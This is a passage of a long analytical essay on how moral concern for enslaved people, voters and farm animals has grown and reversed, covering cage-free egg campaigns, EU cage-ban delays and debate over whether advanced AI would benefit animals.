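Canada resembles the United States in income and culture, and its companies made many of the same pledges. American Ag Network's *U.S. Leads Cage Free Egg Transition* reports that more than 81 per cent of Canadian hens were still in cages when about 40 per cent of American hens were cage-free. Canada has nothing like the American sales bans. It also controls egg production through quotas, and its egg farmers chose to phase out barren cages slowly while keeping enriched ones.

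The United States nearly took a similar path. In 2012 the Humane Society of the United States doubted that it could ever get the egg industry to give up cages, so it supported a federal bill for enriched cages instead. The pork industry helped to defeat the bill because it opposed any federal law on farm animal welfare. If the bill had passed, American producers would have spent heavily on new cages and had good reason to resist replacing them a few years later. The cage-free campaigns therefore succeeded partly by luck, because a bill that campaigners had supported failed.

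Comparing a single company's record across regions is also informative, because its headquarters and stated values are the same everywhere. Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release on behalf of campaigners, collects figures from the companies' own reports. Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 per cent. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, but that none in Greater China did.

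Companies blame a shortage of cage-free eggs in Asia, and supply there is less developed. But Marriott reports that cage-free eggs made up 59 per cent of its egg spending at the hotels it manages in Greater China. The two hotel groups measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a shortage can hardly be the whole reason for the other group's figure of zero. Asia also has fewer laws and weaker campaigns, and the same companies seem to do less where they face less pressure.

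Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* (Mendez and Peacock 2023) is the most systematic attempt to measure the effect of pledges. It compared changes in pledges with changes in housing across 44 countries over 13 years, allowing for legislation and for bird deaths that could distort the figures. It found that each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by an average of 0.035 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, 300 more pledges would raise the share by about 10 points, with an interval of 3 to 18.

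That average gives a pledge from one restaurant chain the same weight as one from the country's largest supermarket. This kind of study also can't fully rule out that countries already turning against cages attracted more campaigns, although Mendez and Peacock tested for this. The effect of a pledge is also not the same as the effect of a campaign, since some companies might have pledged unprompted.

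Open Philanthropy is confident that they would not have, but it funds the campaigns and has stated this view without arguing for it. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* estimates the value of the campaigns up to 2018. The wide range indicates how uncertain such estimates are. Animal Charity Evaluators also says in *Better for Animals* that it does not know how far the evidence from hens and Western countries applies elsewhere.

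### Were the reforms just cheap and popular?

A possible rival explanation is that reforms pass when they cost little and most people already want them. Cage-free eggs cost an American a few dollars a year, and The Humane League (2026), a campaign group, cites a finding that 85 per cent of Americans consider caging hens unacceptable. On this view, another movement or a politician looking for an easy success would soon have won the same reforms without these campaigners.

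Cage reform fits the first half of this explanation well but the second half badly. The reform was cheap and popular in New York and Canada too, yet most of their hens, or the hens that supply them, have stayed in cages. British farmers moved hens into cages during the same years that ministers had Brambell's report on what was wrong with cages. Brown found similar inaction among Britons who disliked slavery. A practice that slightly bothers many people but earns a few people a living can continue for a long time despite public disapproval.

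Fur bans follow their cost to farmers more closely. Britain banned fur farming in 2000, when it had only about a dozen fur farms. Denmark, for years the world's largest producer of mink, killed its entire farmed herd in 2020 because of COVID-19 and later let farming resume. But two countries whose farmers had much more to lose than Britain's also passed bans. The Dutch parliament voted in 2012 to close what was then one of Europe's largest mink industries, and Poland passed a ban in 2025 that gives its fur farmers until the end of 2033 to close.

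World production of farmed fur fell from roughly 140 million animals in 2014 to about 20 million in 2023. Campaigners persuaded many fashion houses to give up fur in those years, but the pandemic and weaker demand in China and Russia also badly damaged the trade. Earlier history suggests that the campaigns could not have caused the decline alone. They had made fur unfashionable in parts of western Europe by the 1990s, but production still grew afterwards as Chinese buyers became richer. Bans can also fail where hardly anyone depends on fur for a living, as in Denver, where voters rejected a ban on fur sales in 2024.

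Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, best support the rival explanation. Campaigners ask companies to buy slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space. Estimates of the extra cost range from about 20 to nearly 40 per cent per kilogram of meat, which matters a great deal to a company that sells mostly chicken. The method that worked for eggs has brought many pledges on broilers but much less change on farms. There is no sign that the public cares less about these birds than about laying hens.

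The Netherlands is an exception. In 2012 the group Wakker Dier began a campaign against the fast-growing chicken it called the *plofkip*, or "exploding chicken". By the end of 2023 all the main Dutch supermarkets had switched their fresh chicken to slower-growing breeds. Dutch farms still raise faster-growing birds for export, so the change came from the shops that campaigners had targeted rather than from the general values of Dutch farmers. It seems that a campaign can win an expensive reform if shops in a rich country act together.

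Between 1991 and 2007 the European Community and its successor, the EU, adopted separate directives on calves, pigs, laying hens and broilers, but none on turkeys, rabbits or farmed fish, which had attracted little campaigning. Many European farmers kept rabbits in barren wire cages much like those the 1999 directive banned for hens. Banning the rabbit cages would have been cheap because the industry is small, and few people would have defended them. This suggests that campaigns helped win the reforms, but the evidence is not strong because campaigners choose the species for which they expect to win.

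Cost and opinion therefore seem to determine which campaigns succeed, but they rarely produce a reform by themselves. Without campaigns, the United States would probably still keep most of its hens in cages, as Canada and Japan do. This is good evidence that campaigns brought the change forward by at least a decade or two, though cheaper alternatives to eggs, or a later generation of campaigners, might eventually have ended cages anyway.

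### The animals these reforms reach

Open Philanthropy estimates that cage-free campaigns have spared more than 300 million hens from cages in the United States and Europe, and thinks they may eventually help more animals than any other welfare reform has. Even so, their total so far is less than half of one per cent of the land animals that farmers slaughter in a single year. Ethical Marketing News' *88% of corporate cage-free commitments have been fulfilled* suggests that only about 11 per cent of the world's hens were cage-free a few years ago. Most farmed fish have no legal protection from a painful death.

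These reforms do not cover most American farm animals. The country has about 315 million laying hens but slaughters more than 9 billion broilers a year, and none of the ballot measures covered how farmers breed or house broilers. The hens that benefit can walk, perch and spread their wings, but most still live crowded together in sheds, and farmers kill them when they lay fewer eggs.

Small reforms might still make larger ones easier. Anthis and Anthis infer from the antislavery movement that small reforms tend to build momentum rather than complacency if advocates present them as steps towards ending the whole institution. Most cage-free campaigns do not do this in public. They ask companies only to switch to cage-free eggs, which is a large part of why so many companies agree.

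## Reversals and stalled reforms

A cage-free pledge or a cruelty law can lead to larger reforms only if it survives. Moral concern has shrunk as well as grown, sometimes within weeks, which makes its growth look less inevitable. These reversals help explain why some reforms last and others don't.

### Beings that no longer count

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that the usual story of an expanding moral circle leaves out those who have lost moral standing. Ancient Greeks gave their gods food and works of art, and consulted them on affairs of state. Today even religious people rarely let a god's wishes block a housing project. The dead have lost almost as much standing as the gods. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul for ever. The college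 now says two prayers a year for him.

The essay also discusses beings that certainly exist. Societies have gone back and forth on whether infants and fetuses count morally. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals but are no longer considered sacred. Gwern also cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in detention in 2008, and doubts that modern prisons are much better than the measured floggings of the past. Some apparent kindness may only reflect safety. For example, the United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, but no traitor could now help a foreign army invade it.

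Part of the complaint is about method. People who believe in the expanding circle count it as progress when a being enters the circle, but when one drops out they say it never existed or never mattered, so by this count the circle can only grow. Gwern asks whether we should call it a shifting circle instead.

The best reply separates values from beliefs about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have not become kinder. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a response on the EA Forum, argues that someone who stops making offerings to Apollo because she no longer believes in him has likewise not become less kind. It adds that factory farming need not show a loss of concern either, since earlier people were often cruel to animals and would presumably have built such farms if they had known how. On this view, the circle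 clearly shrinks when people become more hostile to a group, as some did towards Muslims after 2001.

The reply that only factual beliefs have changed works well for gods but less well for the dead. *The moral circle is not a circle* points out that people have also stopped caring about the idea of gods and ancestors, which is more than a change of factual belief. The fellows of New College could keep their founder's wishes without believing in purgatory, much as an executor carries out a will. The reply also implies that people who began to care about animals only because scientists found that animals are sentient have not widened their values.

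Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, accepts that the circle of moral concern has sometimes contracted and argues that this can be progress, for instance when people give less weight to sacred objects. He also distinguishes the circle's width (which beings count at all) from its depth (how much they count). A society can therefore withdraw most of its concern from a group without declaring that the group doesn't matter.

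Gwern's argument makes it risky to assume the trend will extend to animals, since the trend looks smooth partly because of what people chose to count. The argument does not deny the gains that enslaved people, women and gay people made.

### Rights that people lost

In February 1794 the French National Convention abolished slavery in the colonies. French officials in Saint-Domingue had offered freedom the year before to win soldiers against Spain and Britain. In May 1802 Napoleon's legislature voted 211 to 63 to keep slavery in the colonies that Britain was handing back, and that summer his troops restored it by force in Guadeloupe. Laurent Dubois's *A Colony of Citizens* (2004) describes how people who had been free for eight years fought the expedition. About three hundred of them, under the officer Louis Delgrès, blew themselves up rather than surrender. France did not abolish slavery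 again until 1848.

Napoleon had also sent an army to Saint-Domingue, where it landed early in 1802. News from Guadeloupe convinced many people in Saint-Domingue that the French meant to enslave them again. Yellow fever killed much of the army, and the former slaves won. The decree of 1794 had applied to both colonies, so it can't explain why freedom lasted only in Saint-Domingue, where the people it had freed were able to defend their freedom.

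The American reversal took longer and involved less open war. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments made Black Americans citizens and gave Black men the vote. The historian Eric Foner estimates that about 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, the period from 1865 to 1877 when the federal government tried to remake the South. White supremacist groups used murder and threats to keep Black voters from the polls, and the federal government gradually stopped protecting them. From 1890, Southern states added poll taxes and literacy tests. As a result, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according to C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955).

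New voters can usually use their votes to protect their right to vote, but only if they can reach the polls safely. Black Southerners regained effective federal protection with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, about 75 years after Southern states began rewriting their voting rules. The Fifteenth Amendment, which had given Black men the vote, stayed in the Constitution throughout, and Congress relied on it to pass the 1965 act. So a law that nobody enforces may still make a right easier to recover.

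Forced labour also returned on a huge scale. Anne Applebaum estimates in *Gulag* (2003) that 18 million people passed through Soviet camps and labour colonies between 1929 and 1953. Ulrich Herbert, in *Hitler's Foreign Workers*, counts 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war working in Germany in August 1944, most of them by force. Both governments described many of these people as enemies or inferiors. Ruiz thinks that some beings, such as enemy combatants, have had negative moral weight, meaning that others saw their destruction as good.

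Germany was among the most industrialised countries in the world, yet it used mass forced labour until it lost the Second World War, so industry alone does not rule out the practice. The Soviet camps began to empty within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, and Applebaum argues that his successors knew the camps were losing money. Economic interest therefore seems to have helped end Soviet forced labour, although Stalin had kept the camps open despite the losses.

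People in France and the United States eventually regained the rights they had lost, so these reversals are stronger evidence that progress can be delayed than that those rights might never have returned. But the delay lasted 46 years in France and 75 in the United States, and many people who had once been free, or had once voted, died before their rights were restored.

### Dogs, beef and the German law of 1933

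The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled Japan from 1680 to 1709, issued many edicts against harming animals. They covered horses, birds and especially dogs, and his officials punished some offenders with exile or death. The government built kennels outside Edo, now Tokyo, for tens of thousands of strays, and taxed the public to feed them. Beatrice Bodart-Bailey argues in *The Dog Shogun* (2006) that Tsunayoshi was less mad than his reputation suggests. In her view, he wanted to curb the violence of the samurai, who wrote most of the hostile accounts.

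Tsunayoshi asked for his animal-protection edicts to continue after his death, but his successor dropped most of them within days. The rules had depended on one man and had made enemies of the armed class that had to live under them. His rules against abandoning children, from the same programme, survived him, perhaps because far fewer people objected to them. Japan did not pass a general animal-protection law until 1973.

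Japan's restraint on eating meat was much older and rested on habit as well as law. An imperial edict of 675 banned eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens for part of each year, and Buddhist teaching against killing supported it. Concern for animals was only one motive. Farmers also needed their oxen, and many people thought meat was ritually polluting. Hans Martin Krämer has shown that people ate more game before the nineteenth century than is usually thought.

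The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, wanted Japan to match the Western powers, and its officials associated beef with strong bodies and modern life. Newspapers reported in early 1872 that the emperor ate meat. Katarzyna Cwiertka describes in *Modern Japanese Cuisine* (2006) how the army and navy then taught recruits to eat it. Even so, the average person ate only a few kilograms of meat a year until after the Second World War, compared with about 55 today. Although the official restraint ended within a few years, people kept eating little meat for most of a century, until they could afford more.

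In Meiji Japan, international pressure worked against animals because the countries Japan was copying ate beef. Foreign examples therefore spread whatever influential countries practise, and they helped women's suffrage because those countries had adopted it.

The German law of 24 November 1933 shows that concern for animals can grow while concern for people collapses. Earlier German law had punished cruelty mainly when it happened in public or caused offence. The new law, passed ten months after Hitler took power, banned tormenting animals unnecessarily, even in private, and required permits for experiments on them. Boria Sax, in *Animals in the Third Reich* (2000), treats the concern of some Nazi leaders as sincere, but shows how it served their persecution of Jews. A law of April 1933 had already banned kosher slaughter by requiring that animals be stunned first. In 1942 the regime banned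 Jews from keeping pets.

Politics can therefore separate concern for animals from concern for human rights, even though surveys find that people who care more about one tend to care more about the other. West Germany kept the 1933 law until 1972, when parliament replaced it with a stronger one. German animal-protection societies had wanted such a law for decades before 1933, and it cost farmers little, so later governments had little reason to repeal it.

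### Europe's late promise on cages

Most of the current setbacks for farm animals are delays rather than repeals. In 2018 Compassion in World Farming began a petition against keeping farm animals in cages. It was a European citizens' initiative, which obliges the European Commission to respond, and it gathered about 1.4 million signatures. On 30 June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. In February 2024, according to Playtech's *Comisia Europeană trebuie să prezinte un calendar pentru eliminarea cuștilor din ferme* (2026), the Commission told the organisers that it still meant to act but gave no new date. The organisers sued the Commission the following month.

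The EU's General Court ruled for them on 25 November 2026. UA.News' *EU court finds European Commission inactive on cage ban* reports that the judges held that the Commission must set out a new timetable, but gave no deadline for doing so. The Commission could avoid this duty by formally withdrawing its promise, although Compassion in World Farming says the Commission has confirmed in writing that it has no plan to do so. The ruling therefore makes the promise harder to ignore but does not require a ban on cages.

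A ban on cages for hens is closer. In July 2026 the Commission said it would propose new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of the year, and for pigs by mid-2027. It has given no date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft of the poultry rules that would give existing farms twelve years to convert, possibly until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. The Commission expected to present its proposal on 9 December 2026, after which the European Parliament and member states would still have to agree on it.

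The draft estimates that each egg would cost only about 0.3 euro cents more to produce, a third of which comes from ending the killing of male chicks, and that shoppers would pay about 0.53 per cent more. Even if producers passed on the whole extra cost, someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay only 60 cents more. Farmers face larger upfront costs, and Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști* reports that the farmers' organisation Copa-Cogeca complains the Commission has no credible plan to finance the change. citizens-initiative.eu's *ECI End the Cage Age sues European Commission for lack of follow-up* blames the missed deadline on pressure from the meat industry. The site supports such petitions, so its account is partisan, but the explanation is plausible because a few producers with a lot to lose can easily keep up pressure for longer than a million people who signed a petition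 once.

The delay matters even if the ban eventually comes. EU farmers kept 135.2 million hens in enriched cages in 2025, just over a third of the flock. If the missed deadline delays the whole phase-out by three years, and nothing else would have reduced the number of caged hens, it adds about 400 million hen-years in cages (3 × 135 million).

### Votes, vetoes and missed pledges

In September 2022, Swiss voters rejected a citizens' initiative that would have required all farms to meet organic standards for animals within 25 years and applied the same standards to imports. About 63 per cent voted against it, and only one canton, the city of Basel, voted in favour. Voters had overwhelmingly approved the animal protection law of 1978, but the 2022 result does not necessarily mean that they had come to care less about animals. The initiative would have affected nearly all meat, milk and eggs,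 whereas the earlier law left most of the details and costs for later. The government also used past reforms as an argument against the initiative, saying that Swiss rules were already among the strictest in the world.

In the United States the main threat comes from Congress. After the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules in 2023, members from farm states tried to override them by federal law. The House Agriculture Committee put a clause to do this into its farm bill in 2024, and in 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced the Save Our Bacon Act with the same aim. Neither measure had become law by the end of 2025.

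Both measures left out hens kept for eggs. By then egg producers had spent heavily on cage-free barns, and many would have lost money if cheap eggs from caged hens had returned to the states that ban them. Fewer pork producers had converted. Even so, the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules in July 2025, arguing that they raised prices. Nevada had suspended its own egg law for 120 days earlier that year, when bird flu made eggs scarce.

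Legislators have moved faster against cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024. By the end of 2025, seven American states had passed bans or moratoriums. Hardly anyone was selling cultivated meat, so consumers lost little and few businesses had a reason to fight the laws. The laws close off a possible route to cheaper meat substitutes, though they don't reverse any protection for animals.

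The bans also suggest that concern for animals can provoke opposition. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* warns that if the left becomes more concerned about animals, groups that define themselves against the left may make indifference to animals part of their identity. It suggests that preventing hatred or disgust towards a group may matter more than increasing affection for it, because harming others may be easier than helping them. Most bans on cultivated meat came from conservative legislators, but the states that passed them also have many cattle farmers, so economic interest could explain much of the pattern.

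Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* reports that the companies tracked by Compassion in World Farming had on average moved 79 per cent of the way to cage-free eggs, though many had promised to finish by the end of 2025. Walmart, the largest American grocer, pledged in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, subject to supply, price and demand, and later said it did not expect to meet that goal. A company that stops at 79 per cent has still changed how most of its hens live. But the last fifth may be the hardest, since it probably includes the countries where cage-free eggs are scarcest or the customers least likely to buy them.

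### What makes a reform last

Enforcement made the clearest difference in the human cases. Black men in Louisiana kept their constitutional right to vote for decades after they had lost the ability to use it. The EU's ban on barren cages is much better protected. When Italy and Greece failed to apply it, the Commission took both countries to the Court of Justice and won in 2014. Nobody can take a supermarket to court for breaking a voluntary pledge, so campaigners have to keep threatening its reputation.

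People who benefit from a reform can defend it, as the former slaves of Saint-Domingue did. Hens can't, but producers who have paid for new barns can partly fill that role. Because these producers are protecting their investment rather than the hens, they may also resist further reform. European farmers who bought enriched cages to comply with the 1999 directive, for example, now have a reason to oppose the next ban, though the twelve-year transition in the leaked draft would let them keep using those cages for longer.

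| Reform | Who enforces it | Who would lose from repeal | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on barren cages | Inspectors and courts | Farmers who replaced their cages | In force since 2012 |
| American state bans on selling eggs from caged hens | State governments | Producers with cage-free barns | Mostly in force, with one short suspension and a federal lawsuit |
| California's pork rules | The state government | The minority of pork producers who converted | Upheld in court, but under attack in Congress |
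| Company pledges on eggs | Campaigners | Producers with cage-free barns, if buyers return to cages | Widely kept, but many large buyers are late |

Pressure from abroad helped make abolition last. Napoleon had restored slavery in 1802, but when he briefly returned to power in 1815 he banned the French slave trade, partly to please British opinion. Britain then pressed the restored monarchy to keep the ban. Farm animals have had little help of this kind. Import rules may come closest, because they remove the advantage a country could gain by going back to cages. California already applies its standards to farms in other states, and the leaked EU draft would extend comparable requirements to imported poultry products.

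Habit protects a reform once people no longer think of the alternative. Few Europeans would now accept a return to bull-baiting, even though hardly anyone's income depends on stopping it. Habit protects cage-free eggs much less, because they taste the same as other eggs and a shopper could switch back without noticing. Eating habits mostly work against farm animals. Japan's long custom of eating little meat gave way once the government encouraged meat and people could afford it. People in rich countries now have an equally settled custom of eating a lot of it.

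## Which of these causes would still work after an AI transition

Courts, new barns, foreign pressure and habit have kept past reforms in place, and an AI transition could weaken any of them. It would also change the causes that produced the reforms. The table covers six of these causes, judged on the history so far. It leaves out war and accident because nobody can forecast them. However, an AI transition might itself be an upheaval that gives reformers an opening, as the loss of the American colonies did for British abolitionists.

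| Cause | Helped enslaved people? | Helped people win the vote? | Has helped animals? | Would survive an AI transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic interest | Little in Britain, more in some other countries | Yes, where part of the elite or a party stood to gain | Mostly harmed them, because cages cut costs | Yes, but it could work for or against animals |
| Shift of power | Yes, towards manufacturers with little stake in slavery | Yes, towards industrial towns | Little | Yes, and the shift could be very large |
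| Campaigns | Yes | Yes | Yes, more than any other cause | Only while public opinion still matters |
| Pressure from the beneficiaries | Yes, through revolts | Yes, through riots, strikes and party alliances | No | No, since animals never had it |
| Reasoning | Helped to start the movement | Little sign of it | Recruits campaigners but hardly changes diets | Perhaps, and more strongly if AI systems reason about ethics |
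| Wealth | Little by itself | Little by itself | Allows better laws, but has brought far more farming | Yes, but it could work for or against animals |

### The cause that animals lack

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue won their freedom by force, and suffragists could offer a party their votes. Animals cannot revolt, vote or testify, so every gain for them depends on humans, who have other concerns and most of whom eat animals.

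AI might supply something like testimony from animals. A contributor to Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), the discussion thread for the EA Forum's debate week, suggests software that could decode animals' distress calls would make their suffering much harder to ignore. Lee Wall, a participant in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), thinks a powerful enough AI could in principle read an animal's preferences directly from its brain.

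This might change little for pigs and chickens, because most people already say that farm animals suffer. It could matter more for fish and insects, whose capacity to suffer many people doubt. But testimony protects a group much less than power does. Black citizens of Louisiana could explain exactly what was happening to them in 1900 but still lost the vote.

AI could also stop this cause from working for people. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites extended the vote because workers could threaten them. If machines did most of the work and the policing, strikes and riots would threaten elites much less. Animals would lose nothing directly, but the people who campaign for them rely on elections and a free press, which might then be harder to defend.

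### The debate of March 2026

The debate on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals ran from 23 to 29 March 2026. *Best of*, the organiser's selection, counts 18 posts written for it. The motion, as first worded in *Announcing*, was that such AGI would "probably" go well for animals, and the organiser defined "probably" as a 70 per cent chance. This made the votes hard to interpret. Michael Dickens, who wrote several of the posts, put the chance at about 70 per cent and so wondered whether to vote in the exact middle.

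The forum published the final vote as a chart without numbers. One participant, Steven Rouk, saw "a bit of a majority" against the motion, with one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and few who mostly agreed. The voters were forum users who chose to take part, not a sample of experts.

Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities gave the debate a useful structure in a comment at the symposium. She listed five ways in which good outcomes for people might lead to good outcomes for animals, without claiming that any of them was likely:

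- **Moral circle.** People become safer and richer, and extend their concern to more groups.
- **Resources.** People have more money, and some of them spend it on animals.
- **Technology.** AI solves human problems and, in doing so, removes the obstacles to replacing animal farming.
- **Institutions.** AI helps people build more rational institutions, which then benefit animals too.
- **Moral AGI.** An AI reasons from first principles, gives animal suffering great weight and acts on it unprompted.

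Most of these causes depend on somebody already caring about animals. Money helps animals only if its owners want it to, and McKay asks whether new institutions would have to make animal welfare an explicit aim. But technology could end factory farming even if nobody's values changed. Moral AGI would bypass human values, though McKay worries that developers will instead align AI with today's values.

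Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a chance of about 30 per cent that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans. Aidan Kankyoku, an animal campaigner, put it at 70 per cent in Tremlett's thread.

They were partly answering different questions. Eckerström Liedholm counts AGI as going well for humans even if they end up no better off than now. He counts it as going well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today. He also wrote mainly about wild animals, which vastly outnumber farmed ones. He started at 50 per cent, as someone with no information might, and lowered his estimate because he expects developers to align AI with something close to the average person's values today. He would raise it if he saw evidence that moral circles would keep expanding after AGI.

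Kankyoku's figure was higher, but he still argued that a 30 per cent chance of disaster is far too high to justify neglecting work on animals specifically. The two men therefore disagree much more about the odds than about what to do.

Peter Wildeford, another contributor, distinguished two readings of the motion. He doubted the first, that whatever makes AGI go well for people also makes it go well for animals. The second is that a world where AGI has gone well for people is likely to have fast growth and new technology, which would probably move it away from factory farming. This second reading leads to the economic argument, which was the optimists' main argument.

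### Would cheap substitutes end factory farming?

Erich Grunewald accepts in the same thread that technology has so far been bad for farm animals. He thinks people's values have improved, but that cheap factory farming has outweighed the benefit. He expects food made without animals to overtake ordinary meat, because meat has little room left to become tastier, cheaper or more convenient, while food made without animals has a lot. Another contributor, OscarD, argues that once technology removes most practical constraints, outcomes depend on what people ultimately want, and that more people want animals to fare well than badly.

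Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, expect some technology to replace farm animals as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. The switch to tractors did not require people to care more about oxen. Wall gives a more than 85 per cent chance that factory farming will have disappeared a century after AGI.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* puts the chance that AI ends factory farming at 32 per cent. It gives an 80 per cent chance that cultivated meat becomes feasible and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance that meat made without living animals supplies most of the market. The second figure is lower because automation would make ordinary meat cheap too. Someone with a million dollars who could buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10, or of cultivated meat for $10.25, would buy whichever she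 preferred. Cultivated meat also might not be cheaper for every species. Farmed shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of weight gained, so growing the meat without the animal would avoid little waste.

This is a good objection to relying on price, but the 40 per cent is a guess about the tastes of people, most of whom have never tried the product. The essay cites 13 per cent as the share of consumers who would prefer cultivated meat today. That share could rise a great deal once people have eaten it for years, or fall after a food scare.

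McKay describes further obstacles in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*. She gives example odds, which she says are not forecasts, of 95 per cent for solving the science, 85 for affordable manufacturing, 50 for faster regulators, 40 for weaker political opposition and 70 for consumer acceptance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11.

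However, the last three steps probably aren't independent. A product that consumers love is harder for politicians to ban and easier for regulators to approve. The separate odds allow all three steps to succeed together up to 40 per cent of the time, and at that limit the overall chance would be 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.4, or about 0.32. The same guesses therefore fit anything from a remote chance to roughly one in three.

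Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, likewise expect institutions and consumers to become the main constraint if AI succeeds at the research. Some of these barriers can fall without AI. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* reports that in May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved eating cultivated meat. The ruling could matter to as many as two billion people.

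Substitutes for animal products would reduce what people stand to lose from reform, in the terms of Figueroa and Fouka's model, but would not directly change their values. Concern for animals might follow later, since people who no longer eat animals have less reason to play down what happens to them. But there is little evidence on how strong this effect would be.

Moral concern for animals would still matter if cheap substitutes replaced meat. People also breed animals for research, for fur and as pets, and meat substitutes would do nothing for animals in the wild. Eckerström Liedholm points out that an AI indifferent to wild animals might help people spread them to other planets, along with whatever suffering their lives involve.

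Greater wealth could also let people improve farms instead of replacing them. The essay that gives the 32 per cent estimate expresses the hope that treating animals well will come to cost a negligible share of people's incomes. But a low cost may not be enough, since most of the world's hens are still in cages even though cage-free eggs cost barely more to produce.

### Who would gain power

The history of abolition suggests that the effect of an AI transition on animals may depend on who gains power, what they value and what they stand to lose. Industrialisation helped the enslaved because it strengthened people who had little stake in slavery and already tended to dislike it. An AI transition could strengthen the owners and staff of a few AI companies, the governments that control those companies, or the AI systems themselves.

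AI companies resemble the British manufacturers in that hardly any of their income comes from livestock. They could still lose customers, though. Eckerström Liedholm notes that many users would dislike a model that refused to help plan a meal with meat in it. Many of the people who run these companies also presumably eat meat, whereas few cotton masters owned slaves.

Their values are harder to establish. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering said at the symposium that pro-animal views seemed to him heavily over-represented at Anthropic, but he offered no data. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* reports from its author's experience that many people in AI safety have done significant work for animals. Neither impression is much evidence of the values of executives, investors or ministers, who may have the final say.

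Published documents give less reason for hope. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to the constitution that guides its Claude models. In *AI Alignment*, Peter Singer and three colleagues argue that proposals for making AI follow human intentions or values largely disregard animals.

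How developers build AI also affects whose values count. A corrigible AI defers to the people in charge of it, so its treatment of animals would depend on their values. Its makers' values would matter more if the AI had values of its own. Stewart worries that most operators of a corrigible AI would care less about animals than the staff of a sympathetic laboratory would. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, leaned towards corrigibility because he thinks our present values are probably wrong and wants time to improve them.

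The industrialists in the House of Commons in 1833 were too few to pass legislation without allies. A company or government with a large lead in AI might not need allies. Animals' prospects would then depend on the values of very few people, making the outcome far more contingent than abolition was.

### Longer lives and slower generations

Opinion often changes because the young replace the old. If AI greatly speeds up medical progress, people may live much longer, which would slow this replacement.

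Suppose that the same number of people are born every year and that everyone lives to 80. After 40 years, people born since the start make up half the population, and after 60 years they make up three-quarters. If people stopped dying and births continued at the same rate, newcomers would make up a share of

t / (80 + t)

after t years. They would reach half after 80 years and three-quarters only after 240. If births fell as well, it would take longer still.

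But societies can also change because living people change their minds. Between 1959 and 1971, support for women's suffrage among Swiss men who voted rose from about a third to about two-thirds. If voters are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, a fifth of them are replaced in twelve years. Even if every man who left the electorate had been an opponent and every newcomer a supporter, support would have risen by only 20 points, not 33. Unless turnout changed a great deal, many men must have changed their minds.

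New generations have also done little for farm animals so far. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian barely changed over roughly two decades, even as young people replaced about a third of the country's adults. Children's greater concern for animals also seems to fade as they grow up, and generational replacement changes a society only if the young keep their different values.

Longer lives are therefore a worry, but perhaps a smaller one than they first appear. They would also slow the loss of concern among people who already have it. The speed of the transition may be a bigger problem. If AI remade society within ten years, only about a sixth of adults would have reached adulthood in that time, even with today's lifespans.

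### Stronger advocates and stronger opponents

Campaigns have done more for farm animals than any other cause, and AI could make campaigning cheaper. Lizka and West see promise in AI tools for enforcing companies' commitments and in raising money from people who have invested in AI. A small movement might gain more from cheap research and monitoring than an industry that could already afford both.

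The industry would have the same tools, however. McKay warns in her post on cultivated meat that meat producers, with far larger budgets, could also use AI-written persuasion. AI could change farms too. A contributor to Tremlett's thread fears that systems that detect disease and stress early would let farmers crowd animals more tightly without losing more of them. The same systems could instead help farmers find and treat sick animals. But farmers buy equipment to save money, so they will probably use it to improve welfare mainly where doing so is profitable or required by law.

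Pledges may not last either. Lizka and West doubt that McDonald's, if it still existed, would keep a cage-free egg pledge once AI had transformed the economy. One estimate of a Polish group's cost-effectiveness assumed that company commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West cut this to nine years after a rough adjustment for AI. They don't strongly endorse the figure, but it illustrates how much expected value a campaign can lose if the conditions it was designed for no longer exist.

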